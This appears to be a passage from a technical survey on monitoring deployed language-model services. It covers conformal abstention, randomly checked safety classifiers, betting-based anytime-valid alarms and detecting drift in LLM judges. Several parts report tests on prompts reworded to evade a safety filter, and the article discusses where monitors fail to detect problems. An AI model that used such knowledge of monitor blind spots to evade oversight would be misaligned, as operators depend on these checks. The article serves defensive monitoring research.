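In a simulated conversation, one model asked questions about a passage and another rated the answers. Over 15,000 questions, ExAUL reduced GPT-5.4's error rate from about 19% without abstention to about 11%. When the simulated user tried to cause errors by studying the system's past decisions, the error rate stayed below a more lenient target of 20%.

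No real users took part. In the question-answering tests, GPT-5.4-nano rated the responses using the reference answers, and its ratings agreed with human labels on 91.7% of about 4,300 responses. The 8.3% disagreement is large relative to a 10% target, since a measured error rate of 10% could be anywhere from about 2% to 18% by human labels, depending on whether the ratings were too strict or too lenient.

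### Choosing which cases to check

Checking randomly chosen cases avoids the problem of users deciding what to rate. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that, for each case, either returns a prediction set or passes the case to an expert and gets the correct label, so it gets no feedback on the sets it returns. A safety monitor that handles most prompts automatically and sends a few to a person could work this way.

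Their algorithm sends each case to the expert with the same probability, which for T cases is one divided by the cube root of T, or 5% for 8,000 cases. Otherwise, it draws a margin from a list and returns every label whose probability is within that margin of the most likely label's. With a margin of 0 it returns only the most likely label, and with a margin of 1 it returns all of them.

Each expert label shows which margins would have produced a set containing it. The algorithm rewards those margins, giving more to smaller ones, and gives no reward to the rest. If it checks 5% of cases, it counts any loss of reward on a checked case 20 times to account for the cases it didn't check. This makes the estimated total reward of each margin correct on average. The algorithm is more likely to draw margins with higher estimated totals in later rounds.

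The operator controls the trade-off through β, the reward for a correct set that contains every label. Expected coverage, counting every case sent to the expert as a miss, is at least β minus (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3), where M is the number of margins on the list. This bound holds for any stream of cases fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover users who change their prompts in response to the system.

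Skalse and colleagues tested the algorithm on prompts written to chatbots. A small classifier labeled each prompt as safe or as belonging to one of 13 risk categories. The classifier was trained only on plainly worded prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% on 8,584 such prompts to 59.1% on 6,404 prompts reworded to get past a filter. The algorithm requested labels for about 5% of the prompts in each stream.

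On the reworded prompts, with β at 0.75 and 64 margins, coverage was 72.1% and the sets contained an average of 3.0 of the 14 labels. The theorem guarantees only about 48% coverage in this case. Guaranteeing 90% with the same list would take at least 131,000 prompts, even with β at 1, which removes any reward for small sets. Adaptive conformal inference produced smaller sets at the same coverage, but it received the correct label for every prompt. Skalse and colleagues found the gap surprisingly small.

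This is good evidence that a few random labels are enough to keep a threshold reasonable after a change in wording. It is less clear whether the sets would help a safety monitor. A set that contains both "safe" and a risk category doesn't settle whether to block the prompt, and about a quarter of the sets missed the correct label.

### Alarms that stay valid at every check

Random checks can also show whether a service still meets a limit that the operator tested before launch. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that an operator who repeats a standard statistical test every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year even if nothing has changed. If the daily tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would pass 50% after two weeks.

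Another way to monitor errors is to make a series of bets. Suppose the operator wants to know whether the error rate has risen above 5%. They start with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bet that each checked answer will be wrong. After each check, they multiply the wealth by 4.8 if the answer was wrong and by 0.8 if it was right. They raise an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 20.

If the error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1, so on average the bets break even. If the rate is lower, they lose money on average. If many services all meet the limit and each stops betting when its wealth reaches 20, their average wealth can never exceed 1, so at most one in 20 can ever reach 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole life of the service, however often the operator checks.

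The cases don't have to be independent or exchangeable, as long as the chance of an error on the next checked answer is at most 5%, whatever has happened before. The operator can also change the size of each bet before seeing its result.

The size of the bet determines how quickly the alarm detects a real problem. The multipliers 4.8 and 0.8 work well if the error rate jumps to about 24%, but the wealth tends to shrink unless the rate is above about 12%. Multipliers of 1.95 and 0.95 are much better for detecting a rise to 10%. The wealth then grows by about 2% per check and typically reaches 20 after roughly 145 checks.

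Wealth also shrinks while a service is working well, which delays the detection of a later decline. Farran solves this by dividing the starting wealth among bets that begin at different times, with 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second, 1/12 for the third and so on. The total still starts at 1, so the limit on false alarms is unchanged. But a bet that begins at the 1,000th case starts with only about a millionth of the wealth and must grow by a factor of about 20 million to raise an alarm by itself. At a steady rate of growth, this takes between five and six times as long as growing by a factor of 20.

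Farran's own monitor tests for changes in the calibration of numerical forecasts. It won't flag a model that has been badly calibrated since launch, but a bet against a fixed error limit would eventually detect the problem.

Any such guarantee covers only the quantity the bets are based on. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, used this kind of test to decide when a model had written enough. They compared each token's probability with the one from a deliberately weakened model, and stopped once enough evidence had built up. The guarantee limits how often the system stops too early, and they state that it doesn't cover factual errors. With GPT-4 and Llama 2 models, between 13.2% and 22.7% of the stopped answers were wrong.

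### Drift in the judge

Many operators use a language model as a judge to score their service's answers because human checks are expensive. A drop in the scores can then mean that the service has got worse or that the judge has changed, for example because its provider updated it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. The current judge regularly rescores these answers. A change in the service can't affect them, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings changes, the judge must have changed.

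Li tested this on two datasets, one of chatbot responses and one of summaries. In the main setup, the judge scored a random 30% of new answers and, after every fifth new answer, one of 200 human-rated ones. Li used separate sets of bets to detect falling scores on the new answers and changes in the gap. The chatbot responses were rated on five criteria, and each criterion needed one bet for a rise in the gap and one for a fall, making ten bets. Each had to reach a wealth of 100 to raise an alarm, so the total chance of a false alarm was at most 10%.

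The usual practice is to compute the average gap over a recent window and test it again after every new score. On streams where nothing changed, this rolling test raised false alarms in 75% of runs with the chatbot responses and 67% with the summaries. The betting method raised false alarms in about 3% of runs with each.

Li then changed the judge partway through each stream. In one test, a different Gemini model silently replaced the original and gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. The method detected the change in all 60 runs with the responses and 50 of 60 with the summaries. It never attributed the change to the service, partly because the monitor for the service reacts only to falling scores.

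A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered most scores, which made the service look worse. The method attributes a change in scores to the judge if the gap alarm comes before the service alarm or within a set number of answers after it. With that limit set to 300 answers, it did so in 110 of 120 runs with the responses and in all 120 with the summaries. The median detection delay was 370 answers for the responses and 205 for the summaries.

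In half of those runs, the service had also got worse. The method still reports only the problem with the judge, because a changed judge's scores are no longer reliable evidence about the service. An operator who has repaired the judge should therefore test the service again. When only the service got worse, the method detected it in 41 of 60 runs with the responses and 56 of 60 with the summaries.

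The judge must score the human-rated answers often enough. In a test with an artificial shift in the judge's scores, Li used only 50 of these answers, had the judge score one after every 20 new answers, and reduced the limit to 50. The method then wrongly attributed the shift to the service in 48 of 60 runs with the responses and 58 of 60 with the summaries, because the service alarm came long before the gap alarm.

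The human-rated answers also have to resemble the service's current traffic. If a new version of the judge scores only computer code more harshly, and none of the rated answers contains code, the gap won't change and the method may wrongly attribute the lower scores to the service. Li recommends replacing the rated answers periodically, because people's standards can change too. A judge that has been wrong in the same way since launch won't trigger the gap alarm, so an operator still needs people to check a random sample of live answers.
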